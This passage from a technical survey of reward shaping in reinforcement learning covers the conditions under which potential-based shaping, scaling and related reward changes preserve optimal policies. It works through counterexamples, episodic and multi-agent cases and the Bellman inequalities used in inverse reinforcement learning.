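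Infinite trajectories reveal this bonus, because entering the goal from D earns 1 and never entering earns 0. The corridor has distinguishing actions, so the trajectory theorem applies here even though the diamond test fails.

If every transition is possible and the agent has at least two actions, the graph meets both conditions. Then, for an F that does not depend on the action, having zero curl, being conservative, being harmless and being bounded potential shaping are all equivalent. Jenner and colleagues also use this calculus to pick one standard representative from each family of rewards that differ by potential shaping, which helps measure the distance between two rewards.

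### When chance makes the choice

An F that is not potential shaping may be harmless if it changes rewards only where the agent's choice of action can't affect the next state. Suppose every episode begins in a state s₀ with a single action, and chance decides whether the agent lands in x or y. The agent chooses its actions after that and never returns to s₀. The designer adds a reward of 1 for landing in x and nothing for any other transition.

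F is not potential shaping. It adds zero to the return of every trajectory from x or y, so a bounded potential would have to be zero in both states, and F would have to be the same for both steps out of s₀. Yet the bonus cannot affect any decision, because if the agent lands in x with probability p, the bonus raises every policy's return by p, whatever p is.

The bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged only because all actions in s₀ have the same effect and no earlier decision depends on what happens there. Suppose we add a new starting state u, where the agent chooses between entering s₀ and moving to a state z where it stays forever. With γ = 0.9, the bonus raises the value of entering s₀ by 0.9p. If the original reward is 0.45 for moving to z and zero otherwise, z is the better choice under that reward. With p = 1, the bonus makes s₀ better, so the optimal policy changes even though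 chance still decides what follows s₀.

In this larger graph, potential shaping is again the only harmless addition if all states other than s₀ have distinguishing actions. Under F alone, entering s₀ must be exactly as good as moving to z, whether x is certain to follow or y is. Continuing through x must therefore earn the same as continuing through y.

Here the argument depends on uncertainty about the dynamics, because the opponent needs to vary p. If the designer knows that p is ½, adding a reward of 1 for x and −1 for y changes no decision, since the two cancel on average. A transition graph contains no probabilities, so it cannot show that p is ½.

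The example with u also shows that the necessity result can hold without distinguishing actions, although they are sufficient for it. Jenner and colleagues left to future work whether potential shaping remains the only harmless addition under weaker assumptions than theirs. A graph like the one with u answers a small part of this question, but a general criterion for which graphs force F to be potential shaping still seems to be missing. *Reward Shaping*, in its March 2025 version, cites no result on this point later than the 2022 paper, and Bahrpeyma in 2026 states necessity only for the case without further assumptions about transitions or rewards.

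## Where positive scaling enters, and a limit of the word "only"

The necessity results so far concern a fixed added term, so they do not cover positive scaling, which adds a different term to each reward function R. Jenner and colleagues therefore mention scaling separately and call potential shaping the only safe choice among additive changes. The abstract of the 1999 paper makes a stronger claim, grouping scaling and potential shaping together with a warning against "any other transformation". Whether that claim is right depends on what counts as a transformation.

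### Scaling and adding together

Suppose the designer multiplies every reward by a positive constant c and then adds a fixed term F, so that R becomes cR + F. Dividing the whole result by c changes no optimal policy, so cR + F has the same optimal policies as

(cR + F)/c = R + F/c.

F/c is a fixed added term, so by the additive theorem it is harmless in every environment only if it is potential shaping. If F/c has potential Φ, then F has potential cΦ. So a map from R to cR + F with positive c is harmless in every environment exactly when F is potential shaping.

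The constant c has to be positive. If c = 0, the original reward disappears, and if c is negative, any sufficiently large difference in the original reward changes sign.

Scaling up the original reward before adding a bonus shrinks the range of original rewards for which the bonus changes the optimal policy, but never eliminates it. In the three-state environment without scaling, the bonus of 1 on the detour reverses the preference when the direct route's original reward d is between 0 and 1. Scaling by c = 10 makes the direct route worth 10d while the detour is still worth 1, so the preference reverses when d is between 0 and 0.1.

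Scaling and shaping a reward in either order gives the same family of rewards, since a multiple of a potential is again a potential. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) multiplies the shaped reward by a constant, while Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, scale first and then shape. Both works state that members of the family have the same optimal policies under all dynamics. Neither states the converse, that two rewards with the same optimal policies under all dynamics must belong to the same family.

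### Two rewards that always agree on the best action

That converse is false, though it would be useful for comparing two particular reward functions, such as one written by hand and one learned from data. Two reward functions can have the same optimal policies under every transition function and still differ by more than scaling and potential shaping, as a problem with two states shows.

The states are 1 and 2, the actions are a and b, and γ = 0.5. The reward R₁ gives 10 for a and 0 for b, whatever the current and next states. The reward R₂ is the same, except that it gives 11 when a takes the agent from state 1 to state 2.

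Whatever the dynamics, an agent that always takes a receives at least 10 per step, so the optimal value of each state is at least 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20. No agent can receive more than 11 per step, so no value exceeds 22. Under either reward, therefore,

Q(s,a) ≥ 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 and Q(s,b) ≤ 0 + 0.5 × 22 = 11.

Action a is the only optimal action in both states, under both rewards and every transition function.

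Suppose that R₂ = cR₁ + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for some c and Φ. Both rewards are 0 for b, so 0.5Φ(s') must equal Φ(s) for all s and s'. Setting s' = s gives Φ(s) = 0 in both states, which leaves R₂ = cR₁. The reward for taking a and staying in state 1 is 10 under both R₁ and R₂, so c must be 1. The reward for taking a from state 1 to state 2 is 10 under R₁ and 11 under R₂, so c must also be 1.1, which is a contradiction. Therefore no combination of scaling and shaping turns R₁ into R₂.

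The low discount factor is not essential. If an agent always takes action a, it can collect the extra 1 again only after returning to state 1, so for any γ below 1, starting in state 1 is worth at most 1 more than starting in state 2. Choosing action b therefore gives up at least 10 immediately for a later gain of less than 1.

This doesn't contradict the additive theorem, which requires one F to be safe for every R. Here F, the difference R₂ − R₁, only has to be safe for R₁. It is a bonus of 1 for taking a from state 1 to state 2. The bonus depends on the action, so it isn't potential shaping, and it changes the optimal policy for rewards under which b is only slightly better than a. It doesn't change the optimal policy for R₁ because b is so much worse than a there.

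Many other changes to R₁ also preserve its optimal policies under all dynamics. R₁ consists of eight numbers, one for each combination of state, action and next state. If each number changes by less than 2.5, action a is still the only optimal action under all dynamics, by the same bounds. Scaling and shaping have only three free numbers, c, Φ(1) and Φ(2), so they reach only a three-dimensional part of the eight-dimensional region of rewards that share R₁'s optimal policies under all dynamics.

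This matters for measures of the distance between two rewards. Gleave and colleagues constructed one called EPIC, which runs from 0 to 1 and ignores positive scaling and potential shaping. They point out that a positive distance need not mean any loss, and give the example of an environment where actions have no effect. With all eight transitions weighted equally, the EPIC distance between R₁ and R₂ is about 0.025, but a policy that is optimal for either reward is optimal for the other in every environment.

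The example also shows that the phrase in the 1999 abstract is not true of every rule. A rule that replaces R₁ with R₂ and leaves every other reward unchanged never changes an optimal policy, but it is not scaling, potential shaping, or a combination of the two. The phrase holds for rules that use the same c and the same F for every reward.

### Rewards for states alone

In the example, the reward is attached to the action, so a is good wherever it leads. Making the reward independent of the next state would not change this. If R₂ gave 11 for every use of a in state 1, the same bounds would hold and the same argument would rule out scaling and shaping. But if the reward depends only on the state the agent arrives in, an action is only as good as the state it leads to, and an adversary who chooses the transition function decides which state that is.

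Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call two state rewards behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies for every set of actions, every transition function and every discount factor. They prove that two state rewards are equivalent in this sense if and only if they differ only by positive scaling and a constant. Equivalent rewards therefore have the same standard form, which is found by subtracting a reward's lowest value and dividing by the difference between its highest and lowest values. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) for four states become (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). A constant reward becomes zero everywhere.

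The potential shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s) depends on s' alone only if Φ is the same in every state. The term is then a constant, so adding the constant is the only potential shaping possible here.

Amin and Singh prove the "only if" part with environments in which each action does the same thing from every state. The best action is then simply the one with the highest expected reward on arrival. Take two different standard forms. If one of them is zero everywhere, all policies are optimal for it in every environment, which is not true of the other. If neither is zero, they can differ in three ways:

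- Some state x has the lowest reward in one form but not in the other. Let one action lead to x and another to y, a state with the lowest reward in the other form. In that other form, going to x is the only optimal choice, while in the first form going to y is at least as good.
- Some state has the highest reward in one form but not in the other. The same kind of environment separates them.
- The lowest and highest states agree, but some state s in between has different rewards. Let one action lead to s for certain, and let the other lead to a highest state with probability p and to a lowest state otherwise. The gamble is worth p, so the opponent picks a p between the two rewards of s.

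For instance, suppose three states have rewards (0, 0.3, 1) under one reward function and (0, 0.5, 1) under another. A gamble that leads to the third state with probability 0.4 and to the first state otherwise has an expected reward of 0.4 under both. It is therefore better than the middle state under the first reward function and worse under the second. Utility theory uses the same kind of gamble to measure how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another.

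These environments need only two actions and work for any γ, so the result also holds for a fixed discount factor and a fixed set of at least two actions. The result does require stochastic transitions, because finitely many states and actions allow only finitely many deterministic transition functions, and a small enough change to a typical reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged in all of them.

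### The same ranking of all policies

Requiring two rewards to order all policies the same way also rules out R₁ and R₂. Suppose every action switches the agent between states 1 and 2, and the agent starts in either state with equal probability. Under R₁, the policy that takes a only in state 1 and the policy that takes a only in state 2 both have an expected return of 10. Under R₂, the first policy's expected return is 11 and the second's is still 10. The two rewards therefore order these policies differently, even though they have the same optimal policy.

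It is tempting to conclude that two rewards with the same policy ordering under every transition function can differ only by scaling and potential shaping. Skalse and Abate, in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a counterexample. Their rewards, here R₃ and R₄, are zero except when the agent takes a in state 1:

| Result of taking a in state 1 | R₃ | R₄ |
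|---|---|---|
| Stays in state 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Moves to state 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

If a keeps the agent in state 1 with probability p, its expected reward there is 0.5 + 0.5p under R₃ and 1 − 0.5p under R₄, both positive for every p. A policy's return is this expected reward multiplied by the expected discounted number of times the policy takes a in state 1. Both rewards therefore rank policies by that discounted count, whatever the dynamics. Yet scaling and shaping can't turn R₃ into R₄. The zero rewards for b again force Φ to be zero, so the single constant c would have to equal 0.5 for staying and 2 for moving.

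The ratio between the two returns explains the failure. Under any one transition function, the returns under R₄ are k times those under R₃, with

k = (1 − 0.5p)/(0.5 + 0.5p).

This k falls from 2 at p = 0 to 0.5 at p = 1. Skalse and Abate prove that such a ratio between differences in return always exists when two rewards order policies the same way in one environment. Suppose two rewards order policies the same way under every transition function, with the same k each time. Then, under each transition function, the second reward minus k times the first gives all policies the same return. By the earlier proof, this difference is potential shaping, at least when the agent has two or more actions.

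The example is fragile because all of the reward depends on a single action in a single state. Suppose b in state 1 gives 0.75 under both rewards, and both actions keep the agent in state 1. Then a is better under R₃, where it gives 1, and b is better under R₄, where a gives 0.5, so even the optimal policies differ. Skalse and Abate do not characterise the pairs of rewards that share a policy ordering under every transition function, which they say would take a more careful analysis.

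### Comparing trajectories directly

R₃ and R₄ rank some trajectories differently. In one trajectory, the agent takes a once and stays in state 1. In another, it takes a once and moves to state 2. In both, it takes b forever after. The first trajectory has a return of 1 under R₃ and 0.5 under R₄, while the second has a return of 0.5 under R₃ and 1 under R₄. The agent can't choose between these trajectories in any environment, because both begin with the same action in the same state and the dynamics determine the next state.

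The claim holds in full if two rewards must agree on all such comparisons, including those between gambles over trajectories. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all probability distributions over trajectories from a given state in the same way if and only if they differ by potential shaping and positive scaling. Their proof applies the gamble from the state-reward theorem to whole trajectories. Under the first reward, one trajectory from the state has the highest return and one has the lowest, and any other is exactly as good as some gamble between those two. The same gamble must be exactly as good under the second reward, so the second reward's returns are a positive multiple of the first's plus a constant. After scaling, the returns differ only by a constant, which means the rewards differ by potential shaping.

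A lemma in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) covers the case without a constant, for one known environment. A change of reward multiplies the return of every possible trajectory from the starting states by c exactly when the change combines scaling by c, potential shaping with a potential that is zero in the starting states, and arbitrary changes to the rewards of transitions the agent can never reach.

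### When scaling itself is no longer harmless

Behaviour that is not optimal can carry more information about the reward. A soft-optimal policy maximises the expected return plus an entropy bonus for unpredictability, so it favours better actions but does not always take them. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that potential shaping leaves this policy unchanged but scaling does not. Suppose two actions lead to the same state and one gives 1 more unit of reward. If the entropy bonus has weight 1, the agent takes the better action with probability e/(1 + e), or about 0.73. Doubling all rewards raises this to 0.88, because the entropy bonus does not double.

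Two rewards that have the same soft-optimal policy under every transition function can differ only by potential shaping, again if the agent has at least two actions. This follows from a theorem about a single environment. Skalse and Abate proved that two rewards have the same soft-optimal policy there exactly when they differ by potential shaping, by changes that average to zero over the next states, or by both. Such a difference, used as a reward itself, gives every policy the same return. If this holds under every transition function, adding the difference to any reward preserves the optimal policies, so it must be potential shaping.

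So even R₁ and R₂ have different soft-optimal policies. If both actions lead from state 1 to state 2, an agent in state 1 takes b about 45 times in a million under R₁ and about 17 times in a million under R₂.

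## Results for altered settings: time, actions, endings and several players

The 1999 theorem assumes that the added reward is a fixed function of a single transition, that one agent makes all the decisions, and that this agent picks the action with the highest shaped Q. Several later results allow added rewards that the theorem seems to rule out, each by changing one of its assumptions. Most still rely on terms that cancel when the added rewards are summed along a trajectory, as in potential shaping.

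### Endings

The proof that potential shaping preserves optimal policies relies on the last term of the shaping sum, γᴺΦ(s_N), vanishing as N grows. If the episode stops after N steps, this term remains in the return, and the agent can influence it by choosing where and when to stop.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits, which have rewards of 0 and 100. The potentials of the exits are 1000 and 10, and the starting state has a potential of 0. Suppose the exit with a reward of 0 has the potential of 1000, each exit is one step from the start, and γ = 0.9.

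| Exit | Original reward | Potential | Shaped return, episode stops at the exit | Shaped return, agent stays there forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 1000 | 900 | 0 |
| Right | 100 | 10 | 109 | 100 |

If the episode stops at the exit, shaping makes the left exit look better by 791, although the right exit is better by 100 without shaping. The last column shows why this does not contradict the discounted theorem, which assumes that the process never stops. An agent that stays in the left exit receives (0.9 − 1) × 1000 = −100 at every further step. Discounted to the start, these penalties total −900 and cancel the bonus for entering, but a program that resets the agent at the exit never applies them.

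Setting the potential of every terminal state to zero fixes this, as in the corridor. Giving all exits the same nonzero potential is not enough when γ is below 1 and episodes differ in length. Suppose γ = 0.9 and there is a single exit with a reward of 5 and a potential of −10, while all other rewards and potentials are zero. The agent then gets 5 − 9 = −4 for entering the exit and 0 for staying out forever, so it does better to stay out. Without discounting, the shaping total is Φ(exit) − Φ(s₀), so only differences in potential between exits matter.

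Grześ writes that his doctoral thesis instead set the shaping reward for the final step to zero. The sum then ends one step earlier, at γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_{N−1}) − Φ(s₀), and still depends on the state from which the agent enters the exit. He concludes that the potential must be zero at the goal. Bahrpeyma adds that designers who learn a potential from data must impose this condition explicitly, because learning does not guarantee it.

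A time limit creates the same problem in every state. If the episode stops after 100 steps wherever the agent is, the agent gains by ending in a state with a high potential. The potential therefore has to be zero at step 100, but the same state may need a nonzero potential earlier, so the potential has to depend on time.

### Potentials that change over time

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, allow the potential to change while the agent is learning. For a step from s at time t to s' at time t + 1, their shaping term is

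F = γΦ(s',t+1) − Φ(s,t).

Letting the potential depend on time as well as state drops the premise that F is the same at every time step. The potentials still cancel along any trajectory, leaving −Φ(s₀,0) if they are bounded and zero at terminal states. Shaping lowers the Q-value of every action in s at time t by the same amount, Φ(s,t), so the optimal policies stay the same.

The shaping terms for entering and leaving a state must both use the potential the state had when the agent arrived. Suppose state x has a potential of 1 when the agent enters it, and the designer lowers this to 0 before the agent leaves. With γ = 0.9, entering x adds 0.9. Leaving one step later should subtract 1, which is worth 0.9 at the time of entry and cancels the gain. If the designer uses the new potential instead, leaving subtracts nothing and the agent keeps the 0.9, so an agent that knows about the change in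 advance has a reason to visit x.

The result becomes ordinary potential shaping if the state includes a clock, because each pair (s,t) is then a state with a fixed potential. Necessity also holds if the opponent may choose dynamics that vary with time and the agent has at least two actions. By the argument about trajectories in the structural proof, a bounded F that is harmless in all these environments must sum to the same total along every trajectory from a given state at a given time. The potential Φ(s,t) is the negative of that total.

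The guarantee applies to policies, not to the estimates an agent holds while it learns. The shaped Q-values vary with time, but a simple learner stores only one number for each state and action. Suppose each update replaces the old number, and the learner last updated action a in state s when Φ(s,t) was 0 and action b when it was 2. The number for b is then 2 too low relative to the number for a, so the learner may choose the wrong action until later updates correct the error.

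Eric Wiewiora proved in 2003 that a learner with a fixed potential and initial Q-values of zero behaves exactly like an unshaped learner whose Q-values start at Φ(s), if both choose actions based on differences between Q-values. Devlin and Kudenko show that no choice of initial values can reproduce a potential that changes later. They argue that, for a single agent under the usual conditions for convergence, this difference affects exploration only temporarily. They also tested agents with random potentials that never settled, to demonstrate that an agent can converge even when its potential has not, which some researchers had thought impossible.

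*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on the 2012 guarantee to revise its potential throughout training, requiring only that the potential be zero at terminal states. Bahrpeyma is more cautious. If the potential follows a schedule, adding time to the state is enough. If it depends on a summary such as visit counts, the state must include that summary. If it depends on the learner's own value estimates or stored data, he warns against claiming invariance for the original problem, because the shaped reward depends on the learner's internal state. The sum still cancels along each trajectory if each visit uses a single potential, but the usual convergence proofs assume a reward that depends only on the transition.

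Stored data can also prevent the potentials from cancelling. Many learners keep past transitions in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. Suppose the potential of a state x rises from 0 to 5 after the agent has passed through it. If the program updates the potential of the state being entered but keeps the recorded potential of the state being left, the stored step into x gains 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, while the stored step out of x still subtracts 0. Bahrpeyma distinguishes this error from recalculating both terms with the current potential. The recalculated rewards are ordinary potential shaping, but they change whenever the potential does, so the learner is trained on a series of different shaped problems. He considers the effect of this on learning an open question.

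### Potentials that depend on the action

Advice often concerns actions, such as "brake here", and a function of the state alone cannot express it directly. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003) therefore gave each pair of state and action a potential. Their look-ahead form is

F(s,a,s',a') = γΦ(s',a') − Φ(s,a),

where a' is the action that the agent takes next. The added reward now depends on the policy as well as the transition. The sum cancels as before, but it leaves −Φ(s,a), which differs between actions:

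shaped Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s,a).

An agent that picks the action with the highest shaped Q may therefore choose a suboptimal action. Suppose action a is worth 1 and action b is worth 0.5, and the adviser correctly favours a, giving it a potential of 1 and b a potential of 0. The shaped values are 0 for a and 0.5 for b, so a greedy agent takes b.

The agent has to add the potential back and choose the action with the highest value of

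shaped Q(s,a) + Φ(s,a).

In the example this restores the values 1 and 0.5. At the start of learning, when all stored values are zero, the corrected rule picks the action with the highest potential, so the advice guides exploration. The guarantee here depends on a different rule for choosing actions, so it does not contradict the 1999 theorem, which compares agents that are greedy in both problems.

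### Turning any reward into a potential

Potentials over actions can still fail to convey advice. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015), Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues consider an expert who wants to encourage an action in two states and gives it a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from one state to the other and the agent repeats it, the undiscounted shaping reward is 1 − 1 = 0, so it doesn't encourage the action.

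They wanted the expert to be able to specify any reward, which we call R†, and let the program find a suitable potential. Their method learns Φ as a value function for the reward −R†, at the same time as it learns the agent's Q-values. Once Φ has converged for a fixed policy, it satisfies, on average over next states and actions,

Φ(s,a) = −R†(s,a) + γΦ(s',a').

The look-ahead term γΦ(s',a') − Φ(s,a) then equals the expert's intended reward R†(s,a) on average. The paper also claimed that the shaped Q differs from the original only by the initial potential Φ₀(s,a). If so, starting Φ at zero would make any R† safe to add, and the agent would not need a corrected rule.

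This claim conflicts with the necessity theorem, because most choices of R† are not potential shaping. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found the error in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*. The sum leaves the potential at the time the agent acts, so the correction at time t is Φ_t(s,a). The initial potential is the right correction only for the first action. After convergence, Φ_t is minus the expected return from the advice, so the shaped Q is the original Q plus that return. A greedy agent therefore ends up maximising R + R†, which the method was meant to avoid.

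Behboudian and colleagues tested this in a two-by-two gridworld with γ = 0.3, where reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and the expert gives a reward of 1 for each move away from the goal. Such advice is harmful because it makes avoiding the goal worth more than reaching it. An agent next to the goal earns 1 by entering it. If it steps away and returns forever, it collects 1 from the expert every second step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.3²), or about 1.1. In 50 runs, the 2015 method did not converge to the optimal policy, even with more exploration, while the corrected rule did.

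The 2015 experiments did not reveal the problem because they used helpful advice. In a 20-by-20 grid, the expert encouraged moves right and down, towards the goal. Over 100 episodes, agents with the learned potential reached the goal sooner than unshaped agents, while agents given the same advice as a plain bonus got worse over time. These runs show that the method can speed up early learning, but they do not test whether bad advice can change the final policy.

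The corrected rule slowed learning in the small gridworld when the advice was helpful. If the advice is always positive, Φ becomes more and more negative, so the potential that the agent adds back is lower than the one that earlier shaped its rewards. The correction then discourages the recommended actions.

Behboudian and colleagues propose policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which leaves the reward unchanged. It learns the original Q and the advice value Φ separately and chooses the action with the highest Q(s,a) − ξΦ(s,a). The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls to 0 over a number of episodes, after which the advice has no direct influence on the agent. An agent using PIES found the optimal policy with bad advice and learned faster than an unshaped agent with good advice. In the small gridworld, the best setting removed the advice after about 5 episodes when it was bad and after about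 50 when it was good, but a designer may not know in advance which kind the advice is.

### Bonuses that depend on the past

A designer can also give a bonus only once to stop an agent from collecting it repeatedly. Such a bonus depends on the history of the episode as well as the current transition. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which uses language models to write reward functions, notes that a one-time milestone bonus can still change which trajectories the agent prefers. For example, the agent may take a detour to collect it. The paper does not claim invariance for its generated rewards, and it points out that the results on changing potentials do not cover arbitrary time-varying bonuses.

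A bonus that depends on the past does not change which policies are optimal if it is later subtracted in full. Bahrpeyma describes a method by Forbes and colleagues (2024), called generalized reward matching, that does this. It subtracts each bonus by the end of the episode, all at once or in parts, and adjusts for discounting. With γ = 0.9, cancelling a bonus of 1 two steps later requires subtracting 1/0.81, or about 1.23. The discounted sum of bonuses and subtractions is then zero for every policy. The share subtracted at each step may depend on the past but not on later actions, and the method works only for tasks with episodes.

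Another method by Forbes and colleagues, from 2025, adjusts the bonus using the learner's current estimates of action values under the original reward, so that the best actions stay tied and all others stay worse. This changes a more basic premise of the necessity proof, which is that F is fixed before R and T are chosen. Here the added reward depends on R and T. The guarantee requires the training algorithm to settle on stable policies. According to Bahrpeyma, the method kept the benefit of exploration bonuses in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where earlier corrections based on potentials did no better than unshaped exploration.

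Necessity returns if the state includes everything the agent has learned. Bahrpeyma cites a theorem by Lidayan and colleagues (2025) about an agent that faces an unknown environment and starts with a probability distribution over the possibilities. The best way to learn and act stays the best after shaping if and only if the added reward is the discounted difference of a potential over histories,

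F = γΦ(h_t) − Φ(h_{t−1}),

where h_t is the history up to time t. For an ordinary learner, they prove only that a bounded potential that never decreases during training eventually leaves the policy within any chosen distance of the optimal return.

### Several players

In a stochastic game, the next state and each player's reward depend on the actions of all players. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own. Lu and colleagues add to the reward of each player i a term

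F_i(s,s') = γΦ_i(s') − Φ_i(s),

with Φ_i equal to zero in terminal states. The players may have different potentials. The theorem has two halves:

- Sufficiency: if every F_i has this form, the shaped game and the original game have the same Nash equilibria.
- Necessity: if the added terms do not have this form, there may be a transition function and rewards for which an equilibrium of the shaped game is not an equilibrium of the original one.

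Sufficiency follows from the single-agent result. If the other players keep their policies fixed, player i faces an ordinary MDP, so potential shaping does not change player i's best responses. A set of policies is an equilibrium exactly when each policy is a best response to the others, so shaping does not change the equilibria either.

The proof of necessity uses the three-state construction, in which only player 1's actions matter. It shows that adding players does not enlarge the set of safe terms if the opponent can choose a game in which one player decides everything. It does not settle whether other terms could be safe if the designer knows that every player can affect what happens.

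Even when shaping preserves all equilibria, it can change which one the players reach. Devlin and Kudenko explain that shaping alters exploration, which can lead several learners to a different final set of policies. A designer may want this if the new equilibrium is better for the players. Devlin and Kudenko mention two earlier applications in which potential shaping made convergence to a higher-value equilibrium more likely.

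A nonzero terminal potential can create an equilibrium that the original game does not have. In Grześ's example, player 1 first chooses between a safe outcome worth 9 and a coordination task in which two players earn 10 if they choose the same action and −10 if they choose different ones. Suppose there is no discounting, and the designer gives a potential of 30 to the ending that follows different actions and 0 to every other state. Choosing different actions now earns 20, while choosing the same action still earns 10, so neither player gains by switching. In the original game, either player would gain 20 by switching.

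## Exact results for one known environment

In the necessity proofs, an adversary can choose the transition function, at least within a transition graph. If the designer instead knows the transition function T exactly and will use the reward only in that environment, many more changes to the reward preserve the optimal policies, and all of them can be described.

### Successor redistribution

Suppose action a in state s leads to x with probability 0.8 and to y with probability 0.2, and the reward is 5 either way. If the designer changes the reward to 6 for landing in x and 1 for landing in y, the expected reward is still 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5. Since x is four times as likely as y, each unit added to the reward for x requires subtracting 4 units from the reward for y to keep the expected reward the same. Under T, a never leads to a third state z, so the reward for landing in z can take any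 finite value without affecting the expected reward.

Such a change is called successor redistribution. It replaces R with any R' that has the same expected reward for every state and action:

Σ T(s,a,s') R'(s,a,s') = Σ T(s,a,s') R(s,a,s'),

where the sums run over next states s'. The earlier pair of bonuses for a fair draw, 1 for one outcome and −1 for the other, was a redistribution of a zero reward.

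Redistribution doesn't change a policy's Q-function because the reward enters the Bellman equation only through these averages. Solving the equation for the expected reward shows that the Q-values also determine the averages. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* concludes that successor redistribution is the only kind of change that preserves a policy's Q-function. The returns of individual trajectories do change, since an agent that lands in y now gets 1 instead of 5.

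Many designers use rewards that depend only on the state and action. Such rewards leave nothing to redistribute, but redistribution still matters when combined with potential shaping. Let γ = 0.9, and let the potential be 1 in x and zero elsewhere. Shaping adds 0.9 if action a leads to x and nothing if it leads to y, so the shaped reward depends on the next state. Redistribution can replace both numbers with their expected value, 0.72, which depends only on s and a. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the two steps together can produce a reward that still depends only on the state and action, even when neither step does so alone.

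### The Bellman inequalities

Redistribution and potential shaping leave the optimal policies unchanged, but so do many other changes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* gives the complete condition. R and R' have the same optimal policies under T if and only if some function Ψ of the state satisfies

Σ T(s,a,s') [R'(s,a,s') + γΨ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state s and action a, with equality exactly when a is optimal in s under R.

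The left side is the value of taking a once, if arriving in s' is then worth Ψ(s'). This value equals Ψ(s) for actions that are optimal under R and is less than Ψ(s) for all others. The condition depends on R only through which actions are optimal under it, so the size of its rewards doesn't otherwise matter.

Only one function Ψ can satisfy the condition for a given R'. Every state has at least one optimal action, so the maximum of the left side over all actions equals Ψ(s). This is the Bellman equation for the optimal V under R', which has a single solution when γ is below 1, so Ψ must be that optimal V. The actions that attain equality are therefore the optimal actions under R'. Conversely, if R and R' have the same optimal actions, the optimal V under R' satisfies the condition.

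In the corridor, riding right is optimal everywhere under the original reward, so Ψ must be the value of riding right under the new one. With a prize of 100 and the bonus of 3 for moves to the right short of the goal, Ψ is 100 at D and 2 + 0.9 × 100 = 92 at C. Turning left at D is worth −1 + 0.9 × 92 = 81.8, which is less than 100, and the other positions also pass the test. With a prize of 4, Ψ is 4 at D and 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6 at C. Turning left at D is then worth −1 + 0.9 × 5.6 = 4.04, slightly more than 4, so the bonus fails the test. The test needs only one-step comparisons, so there is no need to work out the value of riding back and forth forever.

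The condition also works as a recipe. Choose any function Ψ and, for each action that is not optimal in s, any positive penalty g(s,a). Let g be zero for the optimal actions. Then give each state and action the expected reward

Ψ(s) − γ Σ T(s,a,s') Ψ(s') − g(s,a),

and distribute it over the next states in any way that has this average. Every reward with the required optimal policies arises like this. Apart from the penalty, the formula is the average of a potential shaping term with Φ = −Ψ. So, up to potential shaping and redistribution, any reward is a table of penalties for wrong actions, each equal to the amount by which the action's Q falls short of the optimum.

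In the corridor, the simplest choice is Ψ = 0 with a penalty of 1 for every wrong action. The bicycle then gets 0 for turning right and −1 for turning left. This reward has the same optimal policy as the original, although it omits both the cost of each move and the prize.

The recipe also shows which fixed terms F a designer can add to every possible reward in a known environment without changing the optimal policies. As in the structural proof, F must keep every action optimal when the original reward is zero. All penalties must then be zero, so F must be potential shaping plus a term whose expected value is zero for every state and action. Any F of this form works, because neither part changes the optimal policies.

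### A simpler problem with the same solution

The freedom to change rewards can make a known problem easier to solve. Joosten and Küfer (2022), in *Hidden Symmetries and Model Reduction in Markov Decision Processes*, treat two decision processes as equivalent if they have the same transition probabilities and the same optimal policies, possibly after renaming states and actions. Their example is a newsvendor who uses a forecast to decide how many newspapers to order each day and cannot return unsold copies. Demand deviates from the forecast by a random amount that has the same distribution every day. Because the forecasts differ, the rewards generally differ from day to day, so the usual methods of merging similar states do not help.

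Joosten and Küfer subtract the profit the vendor would have made by ordering exactly the forecast. Suppose a newspaper costs 1 and sells for 2. On a day with a forecast of 100, the vendor orders 110 and sells them all, for a profit of 110. Ordering 100 would have earned 100, so the new reward is 10. On a day with a forecast of 40, ordering 50 and selling them all earns 50 instead of 40, so the new reward is again 10. The new reward depends only on how far the order and the demand deviate from the forecast, so the vendor faces the same choice every day.

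The amount subtracted does not depend on the vendor's order, so the best order remains optimal. In this model the vendor maximises each day's profit separately, which corresponds to γ = 0, so the potential shaping term is −Φ(s). On average, the subtraction is potential shaping with the forecast order's expected profit as the potential.

### The inequalities of Ng and Russell

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, needs conditions of the same kind. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Take a reward that depends only on the state the agent is leaving and write it as a vector R. Let T_π be the matrix of transition probabilities under the given policy π, and T_a the matrix for an agent that always takes action a. The policy is optimal if and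 only if, for every action a,

(T_π − T_a)(I − γT_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The vector (I − γT_π)⁻¹R contains the value of each state under π. Each row of the inequality therefore requires the expected value of the next state to be at least as high after π's action as after a. The immediate reward cancels because it is the same for all actions in a state. These are the Bellman inequalities again, with π's value function as Ψ.

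*Lecture 23*, from the Indian Institute of Science, gives an undiscounted version that compares the policy with every other policy. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 4¹⁰ deterministic policies, or just over a million. The one-step version needs only 30 inequalities, one for each alternative action in each state.

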